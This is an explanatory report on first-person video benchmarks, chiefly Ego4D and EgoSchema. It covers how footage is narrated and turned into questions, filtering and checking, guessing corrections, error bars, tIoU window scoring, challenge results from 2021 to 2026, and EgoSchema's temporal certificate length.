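# First-person video benchmarks: Ego4D, EgoSchema, EgoIllusion and what they measure

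## First-person video and how it is turned into a test

Egocentric video, also called first-person video, comes from a camera that a person wears, usually on the head or chest, while doing something. It shows roughly what the person sees and what their hands are doing. The literature calls this person the camera wearer, and many datasets shorten the name to "C". Researchers use these recordings to test multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, video or sound as input. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of recordings and questions with known answers on which every model is scored. Many questions are about where the wearer left an object, why the wearer did something, or what happened first, and some are about events that never took place.

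### What a worn camera records

Most video on the web was filmed by someone outside the action who chose what to record. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) describes that choice as both a benefit and a bias of web footage. With a head-mounted camera, nobody picks the moment or the angle. The camera records continuously for minutes or hours, including while the wearer waits, walks around or looks for a clean spoon.

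The camera wearer is mostly out of view, except for the hands and forearms, which often appear near the middle of the frame. A model therefore has to work out who did what from a pair of hands, and when two people cook at one counter, it has to tell the wearer's hands from the other cook's. How well the hands can be seen depends on how the camera is mounted. Grauman and colleagues note that a head camera pointed down shows them well, while a camera at eye level misses work close to the body.

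The picture also moves with the head, and quick turns blur it. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) notes that this motion causes many object-tracking programs to fail, but also gives clues to what the wearer is attending to, since people turn towards what interests them. Objects leave the frame when the wearer looks away and return minutes later, perhaps seen from another side. When the wearer grasps an object, the hand may cover it completely. *Challenges and Trends in Egocentric Vision* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes such blocked views as the most prominent difficulty in fast-changing first-person footage.

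Makers of wearable assistants need machines that can follow first-person video, for instance to warn a wearer who is about to touch something dangerous. Robot builders need them too, because footage of human hands at work can serve as training material. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that Memories.ai, a San Francisco company, pays gig workers to film themselves preparing food, stocking shelves and repairing equipment. The company says it collected more than a million hours in the first month of its trial. The robotics firm Figure also pays people for similar recordings. An assistant mainly has to recall and explain events, while a robot in training needs finer detail, such as how the fingers close on a cup and when they touch it. A model that can name the activity may still lack that detail.

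### From footage to questions

Benchmark builders tend to record video, narrate it, write questions about it, discard the guessable ones, check the rest by hand, and score the answers, in that order. An invented one-minute clip of someone frying an onion can illustrate these steps.

Recording is expensive, so many teams reuse existing footage, very often from Ego4D. Next comes narration. A narration is a timestamped sentence, written by an annotator, saying what the camera wearer does at that moment. In the procedure that Grauman and colleagues used, the annotator watches a stretch of video once, then watches it again and pauses to write a sentence for each thing the wearer does. For the onion clip the result might look like this:

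| Time | Narration |
|---|---|
| 0:03 | C puts a pan on the stove and lights the burner |
| 0:09 | C takes a knife from the drawer |
| 0:12 | C chops an onion |
| 0:22 | C puts the knife behind the kettle |
| 0:27 | C tips the onion into the pan |
| 0:41 | C lifts the pan off the burner |
| 0:45 | C turns the burner down |
| 0:50 | C puts the pan back |

At 0:39 smoke starts to rise from the pan. No narration mentions it, because the annotator's job was to write down what C does.

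A memory question for this clip would be "Where did C put the knife after chopping the onion?" The answer is behind the kettle. The evidence is in a short temporal window, the start and end time of the stretch of video that holds the answer, here about 0:22 to 0:24. Afterwards the kettle hides the knife. A model has to find that moment, or have retained some information from it, and recognize that the knife on the counter is the one that cut the onion. Psychologists call memory of particular events one has lived through episodic memory, as opposed to general knowledge, such as the fact that knives usually go in a drawer or a sink. Here, relying on that general knowledge leads to the wrong answer.

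An example of a causal question is "Why did C lift the pan off the burner?" The answer is that the onion had begun to smoke. Nobody in the clip says this, so a viewer has to infer it from the smoke at 0:39, the lifted pan and the lowered flame. But anyone who has cooked could guess "it was too hot" without watching the clip. To make the question a test of the video, its writer has to include wrong answers that would seem just as reasonable to someone who hasn't seen it, such as to toss the onion, to make room for a pot, to pour off fat or to serve the food.

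The last of the three questions is "Which hand did C use to add the salt?" C added no salt. This is a false-premise question, which is based on something that did not happen in the video. A good reply rejects the premise. "The right hand" would be a hallucination, an answer that describes an object, action or sound that is not in the recording. No temporal window contains the answer, so the model has to cover the whole minute well enough to rule the event out. It also must not infer that C added salt just because people salt onions.

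Language models now write much of the question material. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) gave a language model only the narrations and had it write each question with one right and four wrong answers. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) started from handwritten templates, with gaps for the places and objects of a particular video, and had a language model fill most of them in. This saves work, but faults in the narrations pass into the questions. In HourVideo, narrators called the same dishwasher by different names, including "plate rack". In the onion clip, a writer who had only the table would have to invent the reason for lifting the pan. Chandrasegaran's team ended up writing its causal questions by hand.

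Wrong answers written by a language model can also differ from right ones in ways that have nothing to do with the video. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option while seeing only the answer options. On MMMU-Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

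The builders therefore filter the questions by putting each one to a language model without the video and discarding those it gets right. Chandrasegaran and colleagues used two models and dropped a question if either one succeeded. This also removes sound questions. Random guessing picks the right one of five options a fifth of the time, so two models guessing independently would together remove 36% of sound questions (1 − 0.8²). Mangalam and colleagues accepted such losses because plenty of questions remained. The filter also removes only what its own models could guess, so a later model with more general knowledge may guess some of the questions that remain.

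Finally, people watch the videos to confirm that the marked answer is right and every other option is wrong, and they fix imprecise wording. For example, "Where did the camera wearer leave the keys?" is too vague if the wearer handles several sets in an hour, so the HourVideo checkers narrowed it to where the wearer left the bike keys after returning from shopping.

### Formats, frames and control tests

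Questions are either multiple choice or open-ended. In multiple choice, the model picks from a list and a program counts the correct picks. In the open-ended format, the model writes its own answer. This removes the clues in the options, but someone or something must then decide whether "next to the toaster, behind the kettle" matches "behind the kettle". Mangalam and colleagues chose multiple choice because older automatic measures count shared words and handle paraphrase badly. *Omnia de EgoTempo* (Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended questions and a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer.

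Judge models work much better when they have a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared judge models' verdicts on mathematics problems with those of a rule-based checker. The language model DeepSeek v3 reached an agreement of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Mathematics answers are easier to judge than descriptions of video, however. A judge that compares two descriptions of a kitchen usually has no access to the video, so if the reference answer is "behind the kettle" and the model answers "beside the toaster", the judge will probably mark it wrong, even though both may be true. Long answers, such as an ordered list of eight actions, leave more room for disagreement.

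The frames a model sees matter as much as the test's format. A minute of ordinary video contains about 1,800 still images, or frames, and most evaluations give the model only a fraction of them. Choosing which ones to use is called frame sampling. Plizzari and colleagues express it as a rate, S = N/D, where N is the number of frames and D is the length of the video in seconds. Practice varies widely. The main experiments in *Ego-EXTRA* (2025), a benchmark about experts guiding trainees, used eight evenly spaced frames per clip, while Chandrasegaran and colleagues took one frame every two seconds, or 1,800 for an hour of video.

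Eight frames sampled from the onion clip are 7.5 seconds apart. C takes about two seconds to put the knife behind the kettle, so the chance that a frame catches it is roughly one in four. A model that answers "in the sink" is wrong, but it may not have received a frame that shows C putting the knife away. Sparse sampling is worse for the salt question, because even if no frame shows salt, C may have added it between frames.

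Two control tests show how much of the video a benchmark requires. In the text-only test, the model gets the question and any answer options without the video. In the single-frame test, it gets the question and one still image, usually from the middle of the clip. The middle frame of the onion clip, at 0:30, shows onion in a pan, which is enough to answer "What is C cooking?" but not the question about the knife. If a model does nearly as well with one frame as with the full clip, most of the questions it answers are about a scene and depend little on events over time. A low text-only score is reassuring only if the tested model wasn't used to filter the questions. If the builders deleted every question that model could answer without the video, its low score is a result of the filtering.

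### Guessing and sampling error

The chance level is the score that random guessing gets, 20% with five options and 50% with two. It makes raw accuracies hard to compare across benchmarks, and a simple correction helps. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With chance level c, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

k = (a − c)/(1 − c).

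An accuracy of 60% gives k = (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5 on questions with five options, but only 0.2 on yes-or-no questions.

Examiners have used an equivalent rule for a century. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace it to 1924, in the form R − W/(n − 1), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers and n is the number of options. They also report a long-standing objection to such corrections, that people seldom either know an answer or guess blindly. The same is true of models. A model that can always rule out three of five options and then guesses between the other two will score 50%, and the formula estimates that it knows 37.5% of the answers, although it knew none outright. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) calls marks gained by picking the least implausible option "elimination credit", and measures it by pooling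 the options of several questions into one long list and seeing how far accuracy falls. k can also come out too low, because sufficiently tempting wrong options make a model do worse than chance on questions whose answers it does not know.

The other calculation concerns luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from all the questions its builders might have written. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical distance between that share and the one a limitless supply of such questions would give, is

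√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 56% to 64%. Many benchmarks also report scores by category, and for the same score on a category of 50 questions, the interval is 46% to 74%. A ranking of models on such a category may be mostly noise.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but questions in video benchmarks often aren't. If a recording is badly lit, a model will tend to get many of the twenty questions about it wrong. Miller found the same problem in reading tests with many questions per passage, where in one case the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. For a benchmark with many questions per video, the formula's result is therefore best treated as a lower estimate. Comparisons between two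 models are more precise if both answered the same questions. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and taking the difference question by question removes much of that shared variation, so a gap that looks doubtful from two separate intervals can still be real.

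## Ego4D: recording daily life and finding past moments in it

Ego4D is a collection of first-person video that Facebook and 13 universities built over two years and described in 2021. Its first release holds 3,670 hours from 931 camera wearers at 74 locations in nine countries. The largest earlier collection had about 100 hours, all from kitchens. The team also published five groups of tasks for testing models on the video. One of them, finding a past moment in a recording, was the starting point for many of the memory questions in later benchmarks.

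### Recording and describing the video

Fourteen local teams recruited people through word of mouth, advertisements and community notice boards, and had them wear a camera for one to ten hours at a time. Grauman and colleagues used a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of how people spend their days to decide which activities the footage should cover. They then looked for people who did those activities in their ordinary lives, and gave them little direction. Guidance differed by site. The Bristol team wanted at least two hours from each person across four activities and capped driving at 30 minutes, while the Carnegie Mellon team sought out carpenters, mechanics and landscapers. The 660 hours from India include people making bricks by hand.

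Facebook's own laboratory recorded 400 hours of the footage, 11% of the total, in staged apartments and shops with mock bills and emails. The 206 people who took part make up 22% of all the camera wearers.

The teams used seven types of head-mounted camera (GoPro, Vuzix Blade, Pupil Labs, ZShades, ORDRO EP6, iVue Rincon 1080 and Weeview) so that models would not adapt to the quirks of a single device. The other data captured varies by camera and site. Of the recorded video, 2,535 hours have sound, 491 have a 3D scan of the surroundings, and only 45 have eye-tracking data.

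Each institution set its own privacy rules. In general, wearers gave informed consent, could withdraw at any time, and could review their video and cut parts of it. The teams could leave faces unblurred where everyone in view had agreed to appear, and they did so in 612 hours of video. Staff screened the rest by hand for anything that might identify a person. Commercial software then found faces and number plates to blur. Reviewers corrected its mistakes and dealt with what it could not detect, such as tattoos, phone screens and addresses on envelopes. At Carnegie Mellon, this took 780 hours of work for 500 hours of video.

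Narration came before any other annotation. Two annotators separately narrated each clip of up to five minutes and summarized it in one to three sentences. They were told to imagine describing the video over the phone to a friend who cannot see it. This produced 3.85 million sentences, with averages of 13.2 sentences per minute of video and 7.4 words per sentence. The rate depends heavily on the activity. One video of a person watching television has 0.17 sentences per minute, while one of a person harvesting crops has 63.6.

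Ego4D kept both sets of narrations without reconciling them because none of its own benchmarks used the sentences as correct answers. It used them to find suitable clips and to compile lists of verbs and objects. Later benchmarks, such as EgoSchema, therefore based their questions on sentences that the Ego4D team had not prepared as an answer key.

The team named several biases in the dataset. Camera wearers live mostly in cities and college towns. Because of the pandemic, the videos show a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts at home and few large public events. Camera batteries do not last all day, so people tended to record the active parts of their day. The annotators worked at two sites in Africa, and their narrations reflect local word choices.

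The team favored clips for its memory questions whose narrations contain many different verbs of movement and few repeated actions. This adds to the tilt towards activity, since an hour of sewing on the couch is unlikely to be chosen. Busy clips give annotators more to ask about, but a score on those questions measures how well a model handles a busy ten minutes, and much of a real day is less busy.

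### Four tasks about the present and the future

Four of the five groups of tasks concern what the wearer is doing now or will do next.

*Hands and objects* covers changes of state, such as sawing a piece of wood in half. In a clip of about eight seconds, a model has to find the "point of no return", the frame in which the change begins, and is scored by its error in seconds. It also has to draw a box around the changing object, scored by average precision, which rewards finding the true items and penalizes false alarms. Finally, it has to decide whether any change took place, scored by accuracy.

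*Audio-visual diarization* means working out who spoke when. Models track the faces in view, match voices to people, mark when each person talks and transcribe the speech. Ego4D scores the face tracking with standard object-tracking measures and the other three tasks with error rates, which are the shares of wrongly assigned speakers, wrongly attributed speaking time and wrong words.

In the *social interaction* task, a model predicts whether each person whose face is visible is looking at the camera wearer and whether they are talking to the wearer. The measures are accuracy and mean average precision (average precision averaged over categories).

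In *forecasting*, a model predicts where the wearer will walk and where their hands will move, and both predictions are scored by their distance from the actual positions. The model also predicts which object the wearer will touch next and how soon, scored by a version of average precision that allows five guesses. The last task is to predict a longer sequence of actions, scored by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence into the real one.

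### Episodic memory as a search problem

The fifth task is called episodic memory, a term from the psychologist Endel Tulving. Grauman and colleagues give the example of someone remembering what they ate and who they sat beside on their first flight to France. Knowing the capital of France is semantic memory, Tulving's term for general knowledge. In Ego4D, a model has the whole video when it receives the query and must find the right place in it, so it does not have to remember anything in the ordinary sense.

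There are three kinds of query. A natural language query is a question in words, and the model must return the time window in which a viewer could see or work out the answer. An answer in words, such as "behind the kettle" for the knife in the onion clip, does not count. A visual query is a cropped picture of an object, such as a set of keys. The model must find the last time the object was in view and draw a box around it in every frame of that appearance. For a few videos with a 3D scan, it must also give the direction and distance to the object from where the wearer is now. A moments query is the name of an activity from a list of 110, such as using a phone, and the model must return every window in which the activity happens.

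The paper reports a total of about 74,000 queries over 800 hours of video, but its separate counts add up to about 64,000: 22,602 visual queries, about 19,200 language queries and about 22,200 marked instances of activities.

To write the language queries, annotators watched clips of 8 or 20 minutes, chose one of 13 templates and reworded it to fit the clip. The table gives an invented example for each template.

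| Subject | What the query is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Position before or after an event | Where was the pan before I lit the burner? |
| | Position in general | Where was the kettle? |
| | Contents of a container | What did I put in the drawer? |
| | Number | How many onions did I peel? |
| | The object of an action | What tool did I pick up? |
| | Location of a sighting | In which room did I see the ladder? |
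| | The object with some property | Which bottle was open? |
| | State | Did I leave the window open? |
| | Position of the wearer's own things | Where were my glasses? |
| Place | Where the wearer put something | Where did I put the scissors? |
| People | Partner in an activity | Who did I play cards with? |
| | Partner in a conversation at some place | Who did I talk to in the garage? |
| | Time of a meeting | When did I speak to the plumber? |

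Annotators followed several rules so that each query could be answered with a single window. If two separate stretches of video would each answer a query, the annotator had to discard the query or make it more specific. Annotators also couldn't write queries that needed evidence from several stretches, such as how many shirts the wearer packed if the wearer stopped halfway to make coffee. A window could cover at most half the clip. Queries couldn't require outside knowledge or guesses about motives, so an annotator could ask what a visitor left on the porch but not why. These rules simplify scoring but exclude most questions about causes and about events spread over time.

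The remaining task is largely a search for a brief moment. The average window lasts 9.3 seconds, or roughly 2% of a clip of about 500 seconds. A model may need to go through eight minutes of video to find that window, but it can then ignore nearly everything else.

### Scoring a window

A predicted window will almost never match the annotator's window to the frame, so the score has to allow for partial overlap. The measure is temporal intersection over union, or tIoU. For a predicted window P and a true window T,

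tIoU = (length of time in both P and T) / (length of time in P or T or both).

The tIoU is 0 if the windows do not overlap and 1 if they match exactly. Suppose the true window runs from 40 to 50 seconds and the model predicts 44 to 56. They share the 6 seconds from 44 to 50, and together they cover the 16 seconds from 40 to 56, so the tIoU is 6/16, or 0.375.

Ego4D uses two thresholds, 0.3 and 0.5, so this prediction passes only the first. The final measure is top-k recall, the percentage of queries for which at least one of the model's k best guesses reaches the threshold. The benchmark reports it for k = 1 and k = 5.

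The thresholds are strict for short events. If the predicted window has the right length L but starts d seconds too early or too late, the tIoU is (L − d)/(L + d). To reach 0.5, d can be at most a third of L. That allows an error of 3.3 seconds for a ten-second window, but only 0.7 seconds for the two seconds in which C puts away the knife. A ten-second prediction that contains those two seconds has a tIoU of 0.2 and fails at both thresholds, although it would still help someone find the knife. Low scores on this task therefore reflect both predictions in the wrong place and predictions that find the event but misjudge its start or end.

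### Results from 2021 to 2026

Grauman and colleagues adapted two existing models, 2D-TAN and VSLNet, as baselines for the language queries. 2D-TAN lists pairs of start and end times and scores how well each matches the query. VSLNet treats the video like a passage of text and marks the span that answers the question. On the test set, 2D-TAN's top prediction reached a tIoU of 0.3 for 5.8% of queries and 0.5 for 2.3%. VSLNet's figures were 5.5% and 2.8%.

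The team also repeated the runs with random values in place of the video or the query. Without real video, 2D-TAN still got 2.3% at the lower threshold. Without a real query, it got 3.5%, which is 60% of its full score, presumably because it had learned what sort of moment annotators tend to ask about. Both scores are tiny, so a model can't get far on this task by guessing. But the 2021 models also gained little from reading the query.

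For visual queries, the best baseline examined every frame and succeeded on 41.6% of the test set, where an overlap of just 5% in space and time counted as success. When it searched only the most recent half of the video, its scores fell by 6 to 16% in relative terms. The 3D version succeeded on 1.2% of queries, mainly because the software could work out the camera's position in only about 15% of frames.

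The baseline's score on moments queries depends heavily on the measure used. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 24% of the true instances when allowed as many guesses as there were instances, but its mean average precision was 3.6%. The first measure covers only activities that occur in the video, while the second also penalizes a model for reporting activities that never happened.

Annual challenges followed. *Grounded Question-Answering in Long Egocentric Videos* (Di and Xie, 2023) lists scores on the second version of the language-query test, including one for VSLNet. *OSGNet @ Ego4D Episodic Memory Challenge 2025* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the winning results for 2024 and 2025, and *OSGNet with MLLM Reranking @ Ego4D Episodic Memory Challenge 2026* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives those for 2026. The table shows top-1 and top-5 recall in percent.

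| Year | Model | Top 1, tIoU 0.3 | Top 1, tIoU 0.5 | Top 5, tIoU 0.3 | Top 5, tIoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | VSLNet (baseline) | 5.4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| 2023 | GroundNLQ | 24.5 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 29.2 |
| 2024 | EgoVideo | 28.1 | 19.3 | 44.2 | 31.4 |
| 2025 | OSGNet | 30.2 | 21.8 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| 2026 | OSGNet with GPT-5.4 | 21.8 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 31.9 |

Scores rose at least fivefold by 2025, probably in good part because of more training data. Di and Xie trained a small model on about 11,000 human-written questions, then added about 300,000 that a language model had generated from the narrations. The average of the model's two top-1 scores on the validation set rose from 8.8% to 18.4%. OSGNet also used features from a separate object detector, which helps with queries about small things. It failed on a query about a "fire gun" because the detector had not been trained on that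 category.

The apparent collapse in scores in 2026 is most likely due to a change in the test. Feng and colleagues warn that the organizers may have altered the annotations or the measures, and that the results are not comparable with earlier years. Their figures support this. In 2026, OSGNet without GPT-5.4 scored 21.6% at the lower threshold, while a single OSGNet model scored 28.5% the year before. On a related task, finding the steps of a procedure, OSGNet's score rose from about 41% to 55%.

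The 2026 entry is also the one that uses a current multimodal model. OSGNet proposed five windows for each query. GPT-5.4 then described every 20-second piece of each window, using one frame per second, and picked the window whose descriptions best fitted the query. The right window was among the five for 41.7% of queries but ranked first for only 21.6%, so better selection could have raised the score substantially. The score rose by 0.15 points at the lower threshold and fell by 0.08 at the higher one.

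That is weak evidence about GPT-5.4. The team reranked only 630 queries from a test that had about 4,000, so even a large improvement on those would have raised the overall score only modestly. Some of the model's "wrong" choices may also have been right. Feng and colleagues show a case in which the chosen window fits the query but differs from the marked one. Di and Xie had already noticed that several stretches of a video may answer a query when the annotation contains only one. The rule against such queries evidently missed some. True performance is therefore somewhat better than the results in the table, though it is unclear by how much.

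The task is hard partly because the person asking can't clarify the query. *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (Subedi, Bazzani and Al-Halah, 2026) lets the user respond to the system's first guess, for instance by adding that the mug is the big blue one and that the moment came earlier. The paper reports clear gains on three benchmarks. This is more natural for a wearable assistant than a single attempt, and it makes ambiguous queries less of a problem.

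### From windows to answers

Ego4D's language queries return a pair of timestamps, but someone who has lost their keys wants an answer such as "on the table". *Where did I leave my keys?* (Bärmann and Waibel, 2022) turned the queries into questions with written answers. The resulting dataset, QaEgo4D, has 14,513 questions on 1,325 videos. Ego4D already marked where each answer could be seen, so annotators needed to watch only that window plus five seconds on either side, about 20 seconds instead of eight minutes. They also saw the narrations for that stretch, which kept their wording consistent. The dataset leaves out "When?" questions, which have no natural answer in words.

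Bärmann and Waibel also proposed a stricter notion of memory. In ordinary video question answering, a model knows the question while it processes the video, like a person who is told to watch out for the keys. A person who really forgot their keys did not know that anyone would ask. The stricter task therefore has two stages. A first module E reads the video v and produces a memory e = E(v). A second module Q receives the question q and must answer from the memory alone:

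a = Q(e, q), where the size of e may not grow with the length of the video.

Because the memory has a fixed size, it can't hold the whole recording, or even a short description of every second. The model has to select what to keep before it is clear what will be needed later. One of the tested models kept 16 vectors of 768 numbers each for a video of any length, and the largest memory had 377 such vectors.

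The results were poor for every model. A language model that saw only the question matched the reference answer exactly 9.0% of the time. The best model, which had the largest fixed memory, did so 10.5% of the time. With 1,854 test questions, and treating the two scores as independent, the 1.5-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Models with a fixed memory did roughly as well as those with access to the full video. Bärmann and Waibel suggest that a tight memory may force a model to select what matters. An equally good explanation is that all the models got so little from the video that losing most of it barely affected their scores.

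The blind model benefited from how often some answers recur. "On the table" is the answer to 758 questions and "on the floor" to 480, and "yes" is the answer nearly three times as often as "no". The scoring could also penalize correct answers. Di and Xie show a model answering "in the fridge" where the reference is "inside the refrigerator". Exact matching counts this as wrong, and measures that count shared words give it little credit. Di and Xie also tried a measure of similarity in meaning, but it hardly separated the models, with a blind one scoring 53.8 and their best one 58.2.

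Di and Xie therefore added a multiple-choice version, using the language model Llama 2 to generate three wrong options for each question. They then trained a text-only model, ran it ten times, and removed the questions it answered correctly in every run. People checked the remaining questions for wrong answers and windows, which left 500. Di and Xie's own model, GroundVQA, produces a window along with each answer, so that a user can see which part of the video it relied on.

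GroundVQA chose the right option 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for a text-only model and 25% for chance. After the correction for guessing, the two models' scores are about 34% and 15%. So the filter left many questions that a model could partly guess from the text, since it removed only those that the text-only model got right in all ten runs.

In the most informative test, a version of the model received only the marked window, so it didn't have to search. It scored 53.5%, while a model of the same size that had to search the full video scored 48.7%. With 500 questions, the size of this difference is uncertain, but the model clearly struggled even when shown exactly the right few seconds, getting nearly half the questions wrong. In one case, it mistook a tent pole for something else because the pole filled so little of the frame. For this small 2023 model, recognizing what was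 in the window was at least as big an obstacle as finding it.

The move from windows to answers changed what a score means. It is very hard for a model to pick the correct window by luck or general knowledge, but picking it doesn't show that the model understood what was there. A correct answer is closer to what a user wants, but a model can guess that the keys are on a table without finding the moment in the video, because keys often are. Only a test that scores both the window and the answer on the same questions can distinguish a model that found the evidence from one that guessed well.

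Researchers have since built on these questions, mostly for the stricter memory task. *Exploring Multimodal LMMs for Online Episodic Memory Question Answering on the Edge* (2026) studies how to answer questions from a live stream on local hardware, without storing the video, so that private footage stays with its owner. *Retrieval-Augmented Online Textual Memory for Episodic Memory Video Question Answering* (2026) uses a growing set of written descriptions of what the camera saw as the memory, and examines which of them to give the model when a question arrives. *EGOSTREAM* (2026) reuses 498 Ego4D questions in a larger set of 2,250 from five datasets. Its categories include causes and intentions, which Ego4D's annotators had to avoid asking about.

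## EgoSchema: questions that need minutes of video

The part of a recording that answers an Ego4D language query lasts about nine seconds on average, and a model that has found it can ignore the rest. Mangalam and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built EgoSchema in 2023 to test questions whose evidence extends over minutes. Each of its roughly 5,000 questions comes with a three-minute clip from Ego4D and five possible answers.

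### Writing questions from narrations

The team first cut Ego4D's recordings into separate three-minute clips and kept those with at least 30 narrations, or ten per minute. These numbers were a compromise, since one-minute clips with 20 narrations per minute would have been too short for a test of long videos, and a threshold of five per minute would have let in clips with too little text for good questions. The threshold also excludes clips in which little happens, such as Ego4D's footage of a person watching television.

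Next, the language models GPT-4, Bard and Claude read the narrations of each clip and wrote three questions, each with one right and four wrong answers. The team tried about 85 prompts and read each prompt's results for ten clips. Requesting all the questions and answers at once produced repetitive questions and many errors about which answers were right. Separate requests for each question reduced the errors but not the repetition. The final procedure used one request for all three questions, which kept them distinct, and a second for all the answers.

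The prompt tells the language model to act as a teacher of a class in long-term video understanding and to test whether students can summarize and compare long parts of a video, condense information and pick out the most important parts. It rules out questions that start with "When", "How many" or "How much".

The question writers had only a list of narrations, not the video, and this shaped the questions as much as the prompt did. The list records one small action after another, which suits questions about overall purpose and behavior. A typical one is "What is the overarching behavior of C and the man in the video?" The writers could not ask about the color of a mug, a noise from the next room or the smoke in the onion clip unless a narrator had written it down.

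Even a summary can go beyond the narrations. In one sample clip, C sits in an apartment with a man who plays the guitar and drinks coffee. The marked answer to one question describes their interactions as casual and relaxed, but no narration describes anyone's mood, so the language model inferred it from the activities. In another sample, C and a woman tidy a home while a dog lies down on a bed, walks into the bathroom and walks out again. The language model's marked answer lists "interacting with a dog" among the most important segments, though no narration describes anyone touching the dog or speaking to it, and only someone who watched the video could catch such a mistake.

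### Filtering and checking

A program discarded questions containing words leaked from the prompt, such as "timestamp" or "narrations", and had the language model redo any output in the wrong format. The team then applied the text-only filter, withholding both the narrations and the video. The paper gives no rejection rate for either step.

The team also gave a language model the narrations and the options but not the question. It scored about 20%, the chance level. Mangalam and colleagues concluded that the wrong options already fit the clips well, so they did not use this test as a filter. The result is surprising given their own samples. For the guitar clip, the wrong options include that C is an intruder and that the two are planning a crime together, and the narrations alone make both very unlikely.

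Option length may also hint at the right answer. The team used several prompts to generate answers so that there wouldn't be a consistent bias. In some, they instructed the language model to make wrong answers "significantly longer" than correct ones, and in another, to make the answers similar in length. Still, in the guitar question, which the paper gives as an example from the finished benchmark, the right option has 11 words and the wrong ones have 14 to 17, so someone could answer it correctly by picking the shortest option.

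Employees of Quantigo, a data-labeling company, then checked the remaining questions against the video. They kept a question only if it met all of these conditions:

- A viewer can answer it from the video.
- The marked answer is correct.
- Each of the other four options is less correct than the marked one.
- The evidence takes up at least 30 seconds of video.
- It does not ask how often something happened.

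The third condition allows a true option to count as wrong if it is less complete than the marked answer, so some questions require choosing the best of several defensible summaries.

The first round of checking rejected 75% to 80% of the questions, and more than 97% of the rest passed a second round. Since about 5,000 questions remained at the end, the checkers must have gone through roughly 21,000 to 26,000. Most of the language models' questions were therefore unusable even after automatic filtering. The exact rate should be treated with some caution, because the checkers were told to expect 20% to 25% of the questions to be good, which may have affected how strict they were.

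### The temporal certificate

The 30-second rule uses temporal certificate length, a measure that Mangalam and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. A temporal certificate is the smallest set of sub-clips that would convince a person that the marked answer is right without the rest of the clip. Its length is the total length of those sub-clips. The name comes from computational complexity theory, where a certificate is evidence that makes an answer easy to check, even if it was hard to find.

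Two conventions make the measurement practical. No certificate counts as shorter than 0.1 seconds, since people can't mark shorter stretches reliably. And if the gap between two sub-clips is less than 5 seconds, they merge into one, gap included. Suppose the evidence for an answer lies at 10–30 seconds, 33–60 seconds and 120–170 seconds. The first two stretches are 3 seconds apart, so they merge into 10–60. The third is a minute later and stays separate. The certificate length is

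(60 − 10) + (170 − 120) = 50 + 50 = 100 seconds.

The person checking may also use rules that hold for the whole dataset. In Kinetics-400, for instance, each short clip is labeled with exactly one of 400 activities. Someone who knows this rule needs to see only a fraction of a second of skiing to confirm the label "skiing". Without it, they would have to watch the whole ten-second clip to make sure that none of the other 399 activities occurs.

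Certificate length deliberately excludes the work of searching. One film dataset has models search an average of 110 minutes of video for a moment that lasts about 4 seconds, so the certificate is only a few seconds long. The same is true of Ego4D's language queries. Mangalam and colleagues therefore classify tasks by certificate length rather than video length. They call a task short if its certificate is around 1 second, long-form if around 10 seconds, and very long-form if around 100 seconds.

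EgoSchema is in the last group by this measure, with a median certificate length of about 100 seconds. LVU, a 2021 benchmark of film clips, came second among the 15 datasets the team compared, with certificates 5.7 times shorter, or about 18 seconds. The paper describes the other datasets' certificates as 10 to 100 times shorter than EgoSchema's in one place and 25 to 100 times shorter in another.

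The median is based on 100 randomly chosen questions, about 2% of the benchmark, and on people's judgment of how much video it takes to be convinced. It also partly reflects the screening, since checkers had already removed every question they thought needed less than 30 seconds. The gap is large enough that the ranking is probably right, but the exact multiples are rough.

### Choosing an option is easier than confirming it

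A model may need less video to pick the right option than a long certificate suggests, because the certificate measures what it takes to confirm an answer, while the model only has to find one option more likely than the other four. In the guitar question, the wrong options are that there is growing conflict, that the man is showing C things in need of repair, that both urgently want to solve a problem, and that they are admiring beautiful objects. A few seconds of a man playing the guitar on a sofa make the relaxed option the most likely, but a person would have to watch most of the clip to confirm that the mood was relaxed throughout.

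If knowing that only one label applies shortens the certificate for "skiing" under the Kinetics rule, then knowing that only one of five options is right should also shorten it for an EgoSchema question. The paper does not specify whether the people who measured the 100 questions relied on that knowledge.

Long evidence can even make a question easier for a model that sees few frames. Suppose the relevant activity takes up a share s of the clip and a model gets n frames chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them shows the activity is

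1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If C washes dishes for 100 of the 180 seconds, s is 0.56, and four frames catch the activity 96% of the time. If C spends two seconds putting a knife behind a kettle, s is 0.011, and four frames catch it about 4% of the time. The first question has a certificate 50 times as long, but a few frames are nearly always enough to catch the activity. Some questions, such as how C's goal changed, need several pieces of evidence. But if the clip has three stages of 33 seconds each, six evenly spaced frames will include every stage. The difficulty is then in interpreting the frames and relating them to each other.

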